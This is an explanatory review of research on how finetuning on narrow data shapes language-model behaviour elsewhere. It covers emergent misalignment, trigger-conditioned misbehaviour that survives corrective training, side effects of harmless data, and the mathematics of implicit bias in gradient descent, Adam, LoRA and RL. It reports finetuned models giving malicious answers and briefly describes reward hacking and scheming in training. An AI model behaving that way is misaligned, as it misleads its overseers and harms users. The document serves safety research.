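# How gradient descent chooses what a finetuned model learns from narrow data, and metrics for predicting it

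## What narrow training data leaves open, and why the outcome matters for safety

Finetuning is the further training of an already trained machine-learning model on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. Companies and researchers finetune large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to specialise them in a subject or give them a particular style or manner. Much of this data is narrow, meaning that it covers one domain or one kind of answer and has no examples of how the model should behave elsewhere. Training on narrow data can still change the model's behaviour elsewhere, and since 2025 researchers have found cases in which it changed drastically. In the best-known case, called emergent misalignment, a model trained on harmful answers in a single domain, such as insecure computer code or bad medical advice, begins to give malicious answers to questions on other subjects.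 Why training settles on one way of behaving, when others fit the data about as well, is an open research question, and several groups have proposed measurements that might predict the outcome.

### Finetuning in outline

A language model takes in a text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Pretraining on a very large body of text sets the weights first, and finetuning changes them again. In supervised finetuning (SFT) the dataset consists of pairs, each with a prompt xᵢ and an answer yᵢ, and the trainer adjusts the weights θ so that the model gives the supplied answers a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the training loss. For N pairs it is

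L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to the answer yᵢ after the prompt xᵢ. The loss would be zero if the model gave every supplied answer a probability of one. It grows without limit as the probability of any one answer approaches zero, so a single answer that the model treats as nearly impossible can cost more than many answers that it treats as merely unlikely. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, each time moving the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

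A full finetune can change every weight in a model. Many experiments instead use a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which takes fewer computing resources. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-32 adapter for W, in which B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, holds about 262,000. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can use.

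The usual measure of how far finetuning has moved a model is the KL divergence between its output probabilities and those of the original. For two distributions P and Q over the next token t, the KL divergence is Σₜ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)). It is zero when the two agree and large when P puts weight on tokens that Q makes very improbable. We can use it to measure how much a model's answers to cooking questions have shifted, without deciding beforehand what kind of shift to look for. For a model finetuned on medical advice, cooking questions would be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs in the finetuning data. They would be so to different degrees, since a question about vitamins is much closer to the medical data than one about dinner guests.

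### One dataset, two solutions

Suppose a trainer finetunes a model on several thousand medical questions, each paired with a plausible but harmful answer. At least two different models could fit this data. The narrow solution gives harmful answers to medical questions and otherwise behaves as it did before. The general solution gives harmful answers on every subject. The loss is a sum over the training pairs, which are all medical, so the two solutions have the same loss if they return the same probabilities on medical questions. Adding a million more medical questions would not separate them, because that requires examples from outside medicine.

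The argument is slightly idealised because it assumes that two networks agree perfectly on the training questions, which real networks never do. A small gap in loss might push training toward one policy, but that gap would come from how a network carries out the policies, since both give the same medical answers. We know the narrow solution can be learned in practice because Soligo and colleagues have since trained one on purpose, by adding a penalty on changes outside medicine.

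The medical data also fits other policies, such as "be harmful to anyone who asks for advice" and "be harmful when the prompt looks like the training prompts". Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report a close counterpart to the last policy in *Conditional misalignment*. They finetuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on recipes that were mostly harmless, except that every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient. The harmless recipes were evidence against a policy of being harmful everywhere, and the model did behave well on ordinary test questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, some of its answers were misaligned. The harmless recipes had excluded one broad policy without determining which fish-related prompts would trigger harmful behavior.

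A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the training data about equally well. In this broad sense, the term covers the network's architecture, the optimiser and its settings, and (especially for finetuning) the state in which pretraining left the weights. The research agenda *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* addresses the same issue when it asks which policies a model tends to learn by default when several reach a similar loss, but it prefers the term "generalization propensities". A commenter had objected that work on inductive bias usually concerns a much lower level of description than "scheming" or "doing what the developer intended", and the agenda's author agreed. The objection has some force, since it is not obvious that a theorem about smooth functions can help predict whether a model will turn malicious. Experiments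 therefore have to show whether a metric that borrows from such theory is relevant.

### The emergent misalignment experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues published the finding in February 2025 as *Emergent Misalignment: Narrow finetuning can produce broadly misaligned LLMs*, and a version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. Their main dataset contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that had a security vulnerability. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. They finetuned GPT-4o on these pairs, then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck, what to do when bored, which historical figures to invite to dinner, and what it would do as ruler of the world.

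Some answers advised users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money fast, or called for the eradication of humanity, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports. To measure how often misaligned answers occurred, the original study had a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold was meant to exclude gibberish. According to Nature Asia's summary of the *Nature* version, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, the finetuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original model rarely did. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the finetuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original.

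Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% rate comes from eight questions the researchers selected afterwards because the questions showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the model misbehaves on questions that weren't chosen for their results, and it is still well above zero.

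Betley and colleagues used controls to test whether the misalignment came from finetuning itself or from training on code. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Models trained on insecure code also showed no misalignment on the standard questions if the user had explained that the code was for teaching purposes, even though the code still contained vulnerabilities. This suggested that the apparent intention behind the answers mattered more than the flawed code. This evidence is now weaker, because Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching data does give misaligned answers when the test prompts contain cues from the training prompts. Betley and colleagues also compared the insecure-code model with a jailbroken model, which had been trained to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken model was much less likely to give malicious answers to innocent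 questions, so losing the habit of refusing cannot fully explain the misalignment.

Before publication, the team asked researchers to rate how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible experimental results, which included the real ones. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes the team's summary that respondents found the actual results highly surprising, above all the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. These ratings are weaker evidence than a failed forecast, since nobody had to commit to a prediction, but they do show that not everyone in the field would have expected the results. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the data and can be predicted from the original model's internal representations. If they are right, the respondents lacked a method for predicting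 the effect, and it is less mysterious than it looked.

Other groups soon reproduced the effect with other data. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers at Imperial College London had trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports, and had found higher rates of misalignment than insecure code produced. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, from health and law to car maintenance and mathematics, and wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, slightly more so with the subtly wrong ones, and stayed aligned after training on the correct ones. When asked for ways to get money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about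 cars proposed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. With data written by humans, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only where the finetuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

The same data can produce different results in different models, and even in different runs of the same model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open models on the insecure code, with two random seeds each (the seed sets the random elements of a training run), and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two of the twelve, both above 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies on both seeds. Three more did so on only one seed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap on a ten-point alignment scale was 0.99 in one run (not statistically significant) and 2.06 in the other (significant). With so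 few runs, some of this variation is measurement noise. Still, a predictor that uses only the dataset must make the same prediction for all twelve models, and "broadly misaligned" would have been wrong for most of them in this test.

The single rate also leaves some doubt about what a predictor should predict. Domingues and colleagues define emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that is caused by finetuning, appears when both the prompts and the content of the answers are outside the training domain, and does not merely reflect a loss of capability. A model trained on bad medical advice that gives more bad medical advice does not qualify. They scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in which behaviours had risen. For twelve of their thirteen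 datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no effect. This is fairly strong evidence that the change comes from the answers in the training data rather than the topic or format of the prompts.

### Side effects of harmless data

Keeping harmful data out of training may not be enough to make a model safe, because harmless data can also change its behavior in unrelated contexts. Later in 2025, Betley and colleagues reported evidence of this under the name "weird generalization". In one of their six datasets, a model learned to use outdated names for birds, and afterwards it behaved in other contexts as if it were living in the nineteenth century. As in the medical example, the data fit both a narrow behavior, "use the old names for birds", and a broad one, "answer as someone from the nineteenth century would", and the model learned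 the broad one.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such cases are not flukes. The researchers searched automatically for small datasets that look like ordinary finetuning data but raise the rate of some unrelated behaviour. They collected 6,575 of these datasets for eight behaviours, including the nineteenth-century persona. The increases were often modest, and some datasets failed to reproduce their effect when the researchers trained on them again, as also happened with the weird-generalization datasets.

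Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) study a case closer to commercial practice in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They wrote 200 economics questions and three sets of answers, one with a right-leaning emphasis, one with a left-leaning emphasis and one balanced. The answers were factually defensible, written in dry academic prose, and passed automatic moderation. After checking that each dataset kept to its topic, the researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on each and had another model score the political lean of its answers on topics absent from the data. They measured the shift on each topic as the mean score after finetuning minus the mean score before it. Models trained on the right-leaning answers moved right on most topics, including criminal justice and the environment, and models trained on the left-leaning answers moved left. Answers on everyday subjects such as holidays and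 food also shifted somewhat. Answers to apolitical questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed, and accuracy on a school mathematics test stayed within one percentage point.

Multiple-choice questions, which need no judge, gave the same pattern, so the result does not depend on one model's idea of what counts as left or right. The balanced answers also moved the model to the right of where it had started, even though they were intended to have no slant.

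Graham and colleagues also tested how much of the shift was already latent in GPT-4.1 by putting five of the training pairs into the original model's prompt, without finetuning, and asking the same questions. The answers shifted in the same direction, but much less. It seems that the model's existing associations set the direction and that finetuning pushed the model further that way, to answers the prompted model did not give. On eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", 28% of the answers from the model finetuned on right-leaning economics were extreme, compared with none from the original.

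Part of the extremity may have little to do with ideology. The same model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on leading prompts that invite hard-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on leading prompts that invite hard-left views. A model that had only become more right-wing should not have become more extreme on the hard-left prompts, so finetuning probably also made it more willing to go along with whatever the prompt suggested. That would not explain the results on the open questions, which don't suggest a view, or the directional shift on ordinary topics.

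### The case for prediction, and the case for testing

*Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* argues that the subject matters for two reasons. First, nobody will ever train a model on every context it will meet in use, so its behaviour in the remaining contexts depends on its inductive bias. Second, some kinds of misalignment are hard to select against by looking at behaviour. A model engages in reward hacking when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, and if the grader cannot see the flaw, the hack and the honest solution earn the same reward. Scheming is even harder to select against, because a scheming model deliberately behaves like a well-meaning one in training in order to pursue other aims later. In both cases, a good policy and a bad one both fit the data, just as the narrow and general solutions both fit the medical answers, so more data of the same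 kind will not help. A training process that tends towards the good policy by default would help, but to build one on purpose, a developer has to know which policy the process tends towards.

An audit of a finished model also comes late, because it can find a failure only once the misaligned model exists. Ye and colleagues observe that developers typically catch side effects after training, and often after deployment, because they do not know what to test for until something has gone wrong. They give the example of Claude Opus 4.7. After releasing the model, Anthropic found that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made it more dishonest, which someone reviewing the data would have had little reason to test for.

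A developer who finds the failure still has to work out how to repair it. If they repeatedly add corrective data and retest with the same questions, they keep whatever changes improve the answers to those questions. But corrective data is narrow too, so it fits both "behave well" and "behave well unless the prompt resembles the old training data". Dubiński and colleagues showed that models can learn the second behavior. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard questions, but they gave misaligned answers again when the prompt asked for output in the form of a Python string.

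An opposing, simpler view is that it is enough to finetune a model first and test it afterwards. Emergent misalignment is easy to detect by asking the model a few questions, and it can look easy to undo. Wang and colleagues suppressed it on their test prompts with about 200 benign examples. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few steps during training and found that the models learned the insecure-code task before they became misaligned. Stopping at the last copy that showed no significant misalignment kept 93% of the task performance on average. They conclude that the effect is an avoidable artefact of training for too long. Stopping early is useful advice for a company that adapts a model to one task, whatever the explanation turns out to be.

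Testing is enough in general only if five conditions hold. The tests must include the contexts in which the model misbehaves, and the developer must think to test for the behaviour in question. The model must behave the same way under test as in use. If a model passes after a repair, the repair must have fixed the underlying problem. Finally, the model must cause no harm between training and testing. This last condition holds well enough for a chatbot finetuned on medical advice that has not yet been released to users. In the experiments of Dubiński and colleagues, the condition about repairs fails, and so does the one about contexts unless someone guesses the cue that triggers the misbehaviour. Early stopping also depends on the choice of tests, since a copy of the model counts as safe when a particular set of 240 prompts reveals no significant difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave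 their early-stopped models adversarial prompts, DeepSeek-V3.1 held up about as well as the version trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

Prediction cannot currently replace testing. In the study by Ye and colleagues, machine-learning researchers who read a dataset and guessed its side effect were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But there are practically unlimited behaviours and contexts to test, so even a rough forecast from the data is useful for choosing among them. With such a forecast, testers of a model trained on a business-skills dataset would know to check its honesty before release.

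## How gradient descent selects one solution among many

When a linear model has more weights than training examples, many settings of its weights fit the data exactly but disagree on other inputs. The medical dataset poses the same problem, but for a linear model, simple algebra shows which setting gradient descent reaches. The algebra applies only approximately to language models, and its accuracy depends on how much the model's internal features change during finetuning.

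### The nearest solution

Suppose the model's output for an input vector x is w·x, and training minimises the squared error

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

from starting weights w₀. The gradient is Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ, a weighted sum of the training inputs. Each step therefore moves the weights by some combination of the training inputs, and the same is true of all the steps together. If some weights fit the data exactly and the step size is small enough for training to converge, the final weights w* give w*·xᵢ = yᵢ for every example, and w* − w₀ is a combination of the inputs xᵢ.

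Now take any other weights w′ that fit the data. They give the same output as w* on every training input, so (w′ − w*)·xᵢ = 0 for all i. The difference w′ − w* is thus at right angles to every training input, and hence to w* − w₀. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖w′ − w₀‖² = ‖w* − w₀‖² + ‖w′ − w*‖²

so w′ lies farther from the start than w* does. Gradient descent ends at the solution nearest its starting point, although nothing in the loss rewards nearness. A direction that affects no training output has zero gradient, and the weights never move along it.

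### A shared feature and a domain feature

Suppose each input has two features. The shared feature has size 1 in every input and might stand for "someone is asking for advice". The domain feature has size a in medical questions and 0 elsewhere. Training uses only medical questions, so every training input is (1, a). The target for these inputs is 1, which stands for a harmful answer. Any weights with w₁ + a·w₂ = 1 fit the data, including the general solution (1, 0) and the narrow solution (0, 1/a). The weights start at (0, 0).

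Gradient descent reaches neither of them. Its weights are always some multiple c of (1, a), and fitting the data requires c(1 + a²) = 1, so it ends at

w = (1, a)/(1 + a²).

On a question outside medicine, with input (1, 0), the output is 1/(1 + a²), which is 0.8 for a = 0.5, 0.5 for a = 1 and 0.1 for a = 3. When the domain feature is weak, the narrow solution needs a large weight (2 for a = 0.5), so training puts more weight on the shared feature. When a = 3, the narrow solution needs a weight of only 1/3, and the model shows little of the behaviour on other subjects. This is why researchers have compared the norms of narrow and general solutions in real models.

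The number a depends on the model as much as on the data, because it is the size at which the feature enters the computation. In a language model, pretraining sets both that size and the starting point of the weights. If the weights start at (0.5, 0) and a = 1, the output outside medicine ends at 0.75 instead of 0.5. The model was already halfway to the harmful answer on every subject, so training splits only the remaining half between the two features.

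Adding one harmless example from outside medicine, with input (1, 0) and target 0, forces w₁ = 0, and the medical data then require w₂ = 1/a. Only (0, 1/a) fits both examples, so gradient descent reaches this narrow solution from any starting weights, though it may do so slowly. For a = 0.5, the error shrinks about 18 times more slowly along one direction in weight space than along the other.

Real inputs have far more than two features, and one kind of harmless example leaves the weights on many of them unconstrained. For the poisoned fish recipes of Dubiński and colleagues, let the harmful inputs be (1, a, b), where a marks a request for a fish recipe and b marks any mention of fish, and let the harmless recipes be (1, 0, 0) with target 0. Gradient descent from zero now ends at (0, a, b)/(a² + b²). Ordinary questions get an output of 0, but a question about a fishing trip, with input (1,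 0, b), gets b²/(a² + b²), which is one half if the two features are equally strong. The features are hypothetical, so the calculation isn't evidence about GPT-4o, but it shows that a conditional failure can arise without a special mechanism.

### Gradient similarity in a network

The output f(x; θ) of a network is not linear in its weights θ, but for a small change Δθ it is nearly so:

f(x; θ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ)·Δθ

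where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A step of gradient descent on a training input u changes the weights by −η g ∇f(u; θ), where η is the learning rate and g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Substituting that for Δθ gives the effect on any other input o:

Δf(o) ≈ −η g K(o, u), with K(o, u) = ∇f(o; θ)·∇f(u; θ).

K is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the outputs on the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way. In the linear model, ∇f is the input, so K is 1 + a² between two medical questions and 1 between a medical question and a non-medical one. Dividing the second value by the first gives the 1/(1 + a²) found above. In a network trained on one example, K(o, u)/K(u, u) likewise gives the share of the change on the training prompt u that also appears on another prompt o. If K stayed fixed during training, a network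 trained on squared error would end near the weights that fit the data with the least change from the pretrained ones, and one could compute its behaviour on every other input from the original model's gradients.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested how far finetuning follows this account. They finetuned RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They also computed the kernel from the original weights and used it to classify the same test inputs without changing the model. The kernel did about as well as finetuning on 12 of the tasks. On one sentiment task with 16 examples per class, finetuning reached 89.0% accuracy and the kernel 88.3%. They also checked whether the first-order approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from finetuning, and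 whether the kernel stayed roughly the same. Eight tasks consistently passed every check, though the researchers set the thresholds by hand.

The kernel did badly where the prompt gave little indication of the task. For sorting questions by type, where the prompt added only a colon, it reached 56.0% accuracy, against 80.3% for finetuning. This fits a theorem by Malladi and colleagues that, in idealised, infinitely wide networks, finetuning follows the kernel if a suitable prompt already lets the pretrained model solve the task almost perfectly, because little is left to change. Harmful medical answers do not fit that condition well, since a well-behaved model initially gives them a low probability. The experiments also measured accuracy only on new inputs from the same task, so they do not show whether the kernel would predict behaviour in another domain.

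A weaker form of the account survives even when the kernel changes, because each single step still obeys the formula if K comes from the current weights. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the step for a model that outputs probabilities π as

Δ log π(y | o) ≈ −η A(o) K(o, u) G(u).

G(u) is the gap between the model's probabilities on the training prompt and the supplied answer. K determines how much correcting that gap affects the other prompt, and A(o) converts this effect into a change in log-probabilities while keeping the total probability at one. For example, training a digit classifier on an image of a 4 also raises the probability it assigns to "4" when shown a 9, because the network processes the two images similarly.

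Ren and Sutherland tracked these effects in language models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters during supervised finetuning on 5,000 prompts. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability of several kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. Paraphrases of the supplied answer became more likely at first and then less likely. They explain that G shrinks as the model learns, until training on the supplied answer raises the paraphrases' probability by less than it lowers it. The probability of random strings of words fell from the start. However, the probability of the answer to a different training question kept rising, even though the data never paired that answer with the prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this causes some hallucinations, in which a finetuned model answers one question with material from another. The result also directly shows a trained answer spreading to prompts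 that did not call for it, although those prompts came from the same dataset rather than a different domain.

### Cross-entropy and the maximum margin

Language models train on the log-probability loss of supervised finetuning, also called cross-entropy, and for this loss there is no exact fit to be nearest to, since bringing it to zero would take infinitely large weights. For a linear model that chooses between two classes, labelled yᵢ = +1 and yᵢ = −1, the loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)). *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), by Daniel Soudry and colleagues, treats the case in which some weights classify every training example correctly. Gradient descent then makes the weights grow without limit, but their direction settles on the one with the largest margin,

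minᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ / ‖w‖,

which is the score of the least securely classified example per unit of weight norm. Once the scores are large, the gradient from each example shrinks like exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ), so the examples with the lowest scores supply almost all further movement, and the weights turn towards whatever raises those scores fastest. An equivalent description is that training finds the direction of the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1. The preference for a small norm is still there, but the starting point drops out in the limit. It would not drop out of a real finetuning run, since the norm grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

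For medical data alone, the maximum-margin direction in the two-feature example is again (1, a), and the score outside medicine is again 1/(1 + a²) of the score on medical questions. But the scores are now log-odds, and the same change in log-odds can mean very different changes in probability. Suppose the pretrained model starts with log-odds of −6 for a harmful answer on every subject, a probability of about 0.25%, and training raises the probability on medical questions to 99%. The log-odds rise by 10.6 on medical questions and by 10.6/(1 + a²) elsewhere. The probability of a harmful answer outside medicine is then 0.7% for a = 3, 33% for a = 1 and 92% for a = 0.5.

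If training continues until the medical probability reaches 99.99%, the figure for a = 1 rises from 33% to 83%. Late training can therefore have a large effect outside the training domain even when it barely changes the results within it. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. This effect could explain their finding, although they did not test it.

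### What Adam and LoRA change

Most finetuning uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient plus a small constant ε. Early in training, this makes every weight move by about the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. In the two-feature example, the weights therefore move along (1, 1) instead of (1, a) and end at (1, 1)/(1 + a), the solution with the smallest maximum weight. The output outside medicine is 1/(1 + a), which for a = 3 is 0.25, compared with 0.1 under plain gradient descent. Since both weights change equally however strong the domain feature is, more of the behaviour spreads than under plain gradient descent when that feature is strong, and less when it is weak (for example, a = 0.5). The kernel that Malladi and colleagues derive for this stage of Adam, ∇f(o)·sign(∇f(u)), gives the same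 result.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves the corresponding theorem for cross-entropy. In a linear classifier, Adam converges to the direction with the largest margin per unit of max-norm (the size of the largest weight), whereas gradient descent maximises the margin per unit of Euclidean norm. An earlier analysis had concluded that Adam reaches the same solution as gradient descent. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) reconciles the two results. While the gradients are large compared with ε, Adam's steps follow the signs of the gradients, and the weights nearly reach the max-norm solution. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the steps are proportional to the gradient, and the weights slowly turn towards the Euclidean solution.

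For small ε, the updates change long before training gets close to the Euclidean solution. If the step size decays as t^(−p), with p between 1/3 and 1, the updates change after a number of steps of order (log(1/ε))^(1/(1−p)), while getting close to the Euclidean solution takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. A common default for ε is 10⁻⁸. The constants in these formulas depend on the data, so they don't give a step count for a language model, but a run of a few hundred or a few thousand steps seems more likely to end in the earlier phase.

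Both theorems assume that every step uses the whole dataset. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studies Adam with one example per step and constructs datasets on which it does converge to the Euclidean solution. Finetuning normally uses small batches, which lie between these cases, so even for linear models we can't tell from the theory which norm a given Adam run favours.

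Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA should have nearly the same bias as full finetuning, at least under plain gradient descent. When training starts, one of the adapter's two thin matrices is zero and the other is random, so the adapter's gradient is a random projection of the gradient for the full weight matrix. Random projections into enough dimensions roughly preserve inner products, and the tangent kernel is an inner product, so an adapter of sufficient rank has nearly the same kernel as a full finetune. The theorem is useful only where full finetuning already follows its kernel. It does not extend to Adam, which would take the signs of the projected gradients and so fail to preserve their inner products. Later in training, both thin matrices have moved, and the adapter's limited rank may matter too. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that LoRA and full finetuning produce equally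 general solutions in the emergent-misalignment experiments.

### Imitation and reinforcement

Supervised finetuning prescribes which answer the model must learn. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The method is on-policy if the answers always come from the current version of the model. Several answers may earn the full score, so the reward alone may not determine which one the model learns. Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 for two correct answers and 0.6 for a wrong one. RL with a reward of 1 for either correct answer scales both up by the same factor, to 0.75 and 0.25. Supervised finetuning on a dataset that always gives the rarer correct answer pushes that answer to 1. Both models are now always correct, but the KL divergence from the original model is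 0.92 after RL and 2.30 after supervised finetuning.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that this holds more generally. With a right-or-wrong reward, and under regularity conditions that include a convex set of available policies, on-policy RL converges to the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. Training again selects the nearest solution, but distance is measured between output probabilities instead of weights. A large network's possible output distributions do not form a convex set, so the proof does not cover language models, for which the evidence is experimental.

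In those experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can, trying dozens of settings for both methods. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained with RL kept more of their earlier abilities. They then looked for a quantity that would predict this loss of earlier abilities, called forgetting, under either method. In a small image-classification set-up, a quadratic function of the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%, and changes in activations for 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

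A further test supports the idea that forgetting depends on KL distance rather than on RL itself. In the image set-up, where the nearest correct distribution can be calculated, supervised finetuning on labels drawn from that distribution caused even less forgetting than RL.

Researchers now dispute whether on-policy data is what reduces forgetting in language models. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small student models to match the next-token probabilities of larger teacher models. They compared training texts from the student with texts from the teacher and kept the rest of the procedure the same. At the lower of two learning rates, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, with little difference between student and teacher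 texts. With one of the two loss functions, the lower rate avoided most of the forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy on the new task.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other. The proof in *RL's Razor* depends on there being a set of equally good answers, so that training can end at the nearest one. A student that must match its teacher's probabilities has no such set, because its target at every token is the same whoever wrote the text. But the result of Piskorz and colleagues gives reason to distrust any comparison of supervised finetuning with RL at a single learning rate, since lowering the learning rate alone can reduce forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues partly guard against this by comparing the best trade-offs each method reached over many settings. The starting distribution may also matter. In simulations with bell-shaped distributions, *Retaining by Doing* (2025)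 finds that supervised finetuning can forget less than RL if the original distribution has a single peak, while RL forgets less if it has several peaks, which is arguably closer to a language model.

KL divergence on the training task is also a coarse guide to how finetuning changes behavior on other tasks. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that models finetuned on school mathematics scored lower on safety and helpfulness the larger their KL divergence from the original model, and that larger models lost less. A theorem in *TMS* (2026) shows that if every answer has a score between 0 and 1, finetuning changes the average score on a set of prompts by at most the average of √(2·KL) over those same prompts. Bounding the change on cooking questions therefore requires measuring the divergence on cooking questions. The narrow and the general solution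 have the same KL divergence on medical questions and differ only on other questions. The bias described in *RL's Razor* concerns which correct answers a model learns within the task, and it does not by itself determine which of those two solutions the model learns.

Some methods also train against bad answers, which adds another bias. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, typically written in advance by people or other models. Ren and Sutherland show that lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer moves most of the freed probability to whatever was most likely before, which may be neither answer in the pair. They call this the squeezing effect. In their DPO runs, almost every answer they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones, while the log-probability of the model's most likely tokens rose from −113 to −63 within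 eight passes through the data. The effect is weaker if the model itself generates the rejected answers, because those answers start out more likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a widely used form of on-policy RL, in which the training answers change at every iteration.

### When the features change

In the nearest-solution argument, the features are fixed and training adjusts only their weights. In a network, training can also strengthen or weaken the features, which changes the tangent kernel. The smallest model with this property multiplies two weights for every feature, and its output is Σ_d v_d w_d x_d. Its kernel between inputs o and u is Σ_d (v_d² + w_d²) o_d u_d. As training enlarges v_d and w_d for a feature, that feature counts for more in the similarity between inputs, and the next step enlarges them faster.

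*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) solves a version of this model that is pretrained on one task and then finetuned on another. The paper proves that training ends at the solution with the smallest total penalty. Each feature has its own penalty, which depends on the weight β_d = v_d w_d that finetuning gives it. When β_d is small relative to a constant set by the initial scales and by pretraining, the penalty grows like β_d², as in the linear account. When β_d is large, the penalty grows roughly like |β_d|. In most settings, features that the model used in pretraining have a lower penalty, so finetuning tends to reuse them.

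In the two-feature example, suppose the penalty is still quadratic, but each squared weight is divided by the strength its feature acquired in pretraining, p₁ for the shared feature and p₂ for the domain feature. The output outside medicine then becomes p₁/(p₁ + a²p₂). With a = 1 and a shared feature four times as strong as the domain feature, it is 0.8 instead of 0.5. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, training uses only the feature that can fit the data with the smaller weight, instead of mixing the two. That is the shared feature when a is below 1 and the domain feature when a is above 1. The table shows the output outside medicine under each of the three norms.

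| Size a of the domain feature | Smallest Euclidean norm (gradient descent, fixed features) | Smallest maximum weight (updates by sign) | Smallest sum of absolute weights (changing features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | undecided |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |

The linear account predicts a blend of the narrow and general solutions, but a model that learns features can end up with just one of them. Near a = 1, a small difference in the strength of a feature would change which one. This could be why two runs on the same data sometimes ended differently in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, but measurement noise could also explain the difference.

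A description of the dataset is not enough to determine which regime applies. In the model of Anguita and colleagues, the relative scale of the two layers at the start of pretraining does not affect what pretraining learns, but it does affect how the model generalises after finetuning. They also prove that no initial scale gives a model both the full preference for few features and the full preference for features from pretraining. To test the theory on a deep network, they pretrained an image classifier on 98 classes and finetuned it on two others, over fifty random choices of the two. Scaling down the earlier layers improved accuracy on the new classes, as the theory predicted, although the order of neighbouring settings was not always consistent. The network's internal representation also became more compact during finetuning while staying aligned with the pretrained one, which is evidence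 that the features changed.

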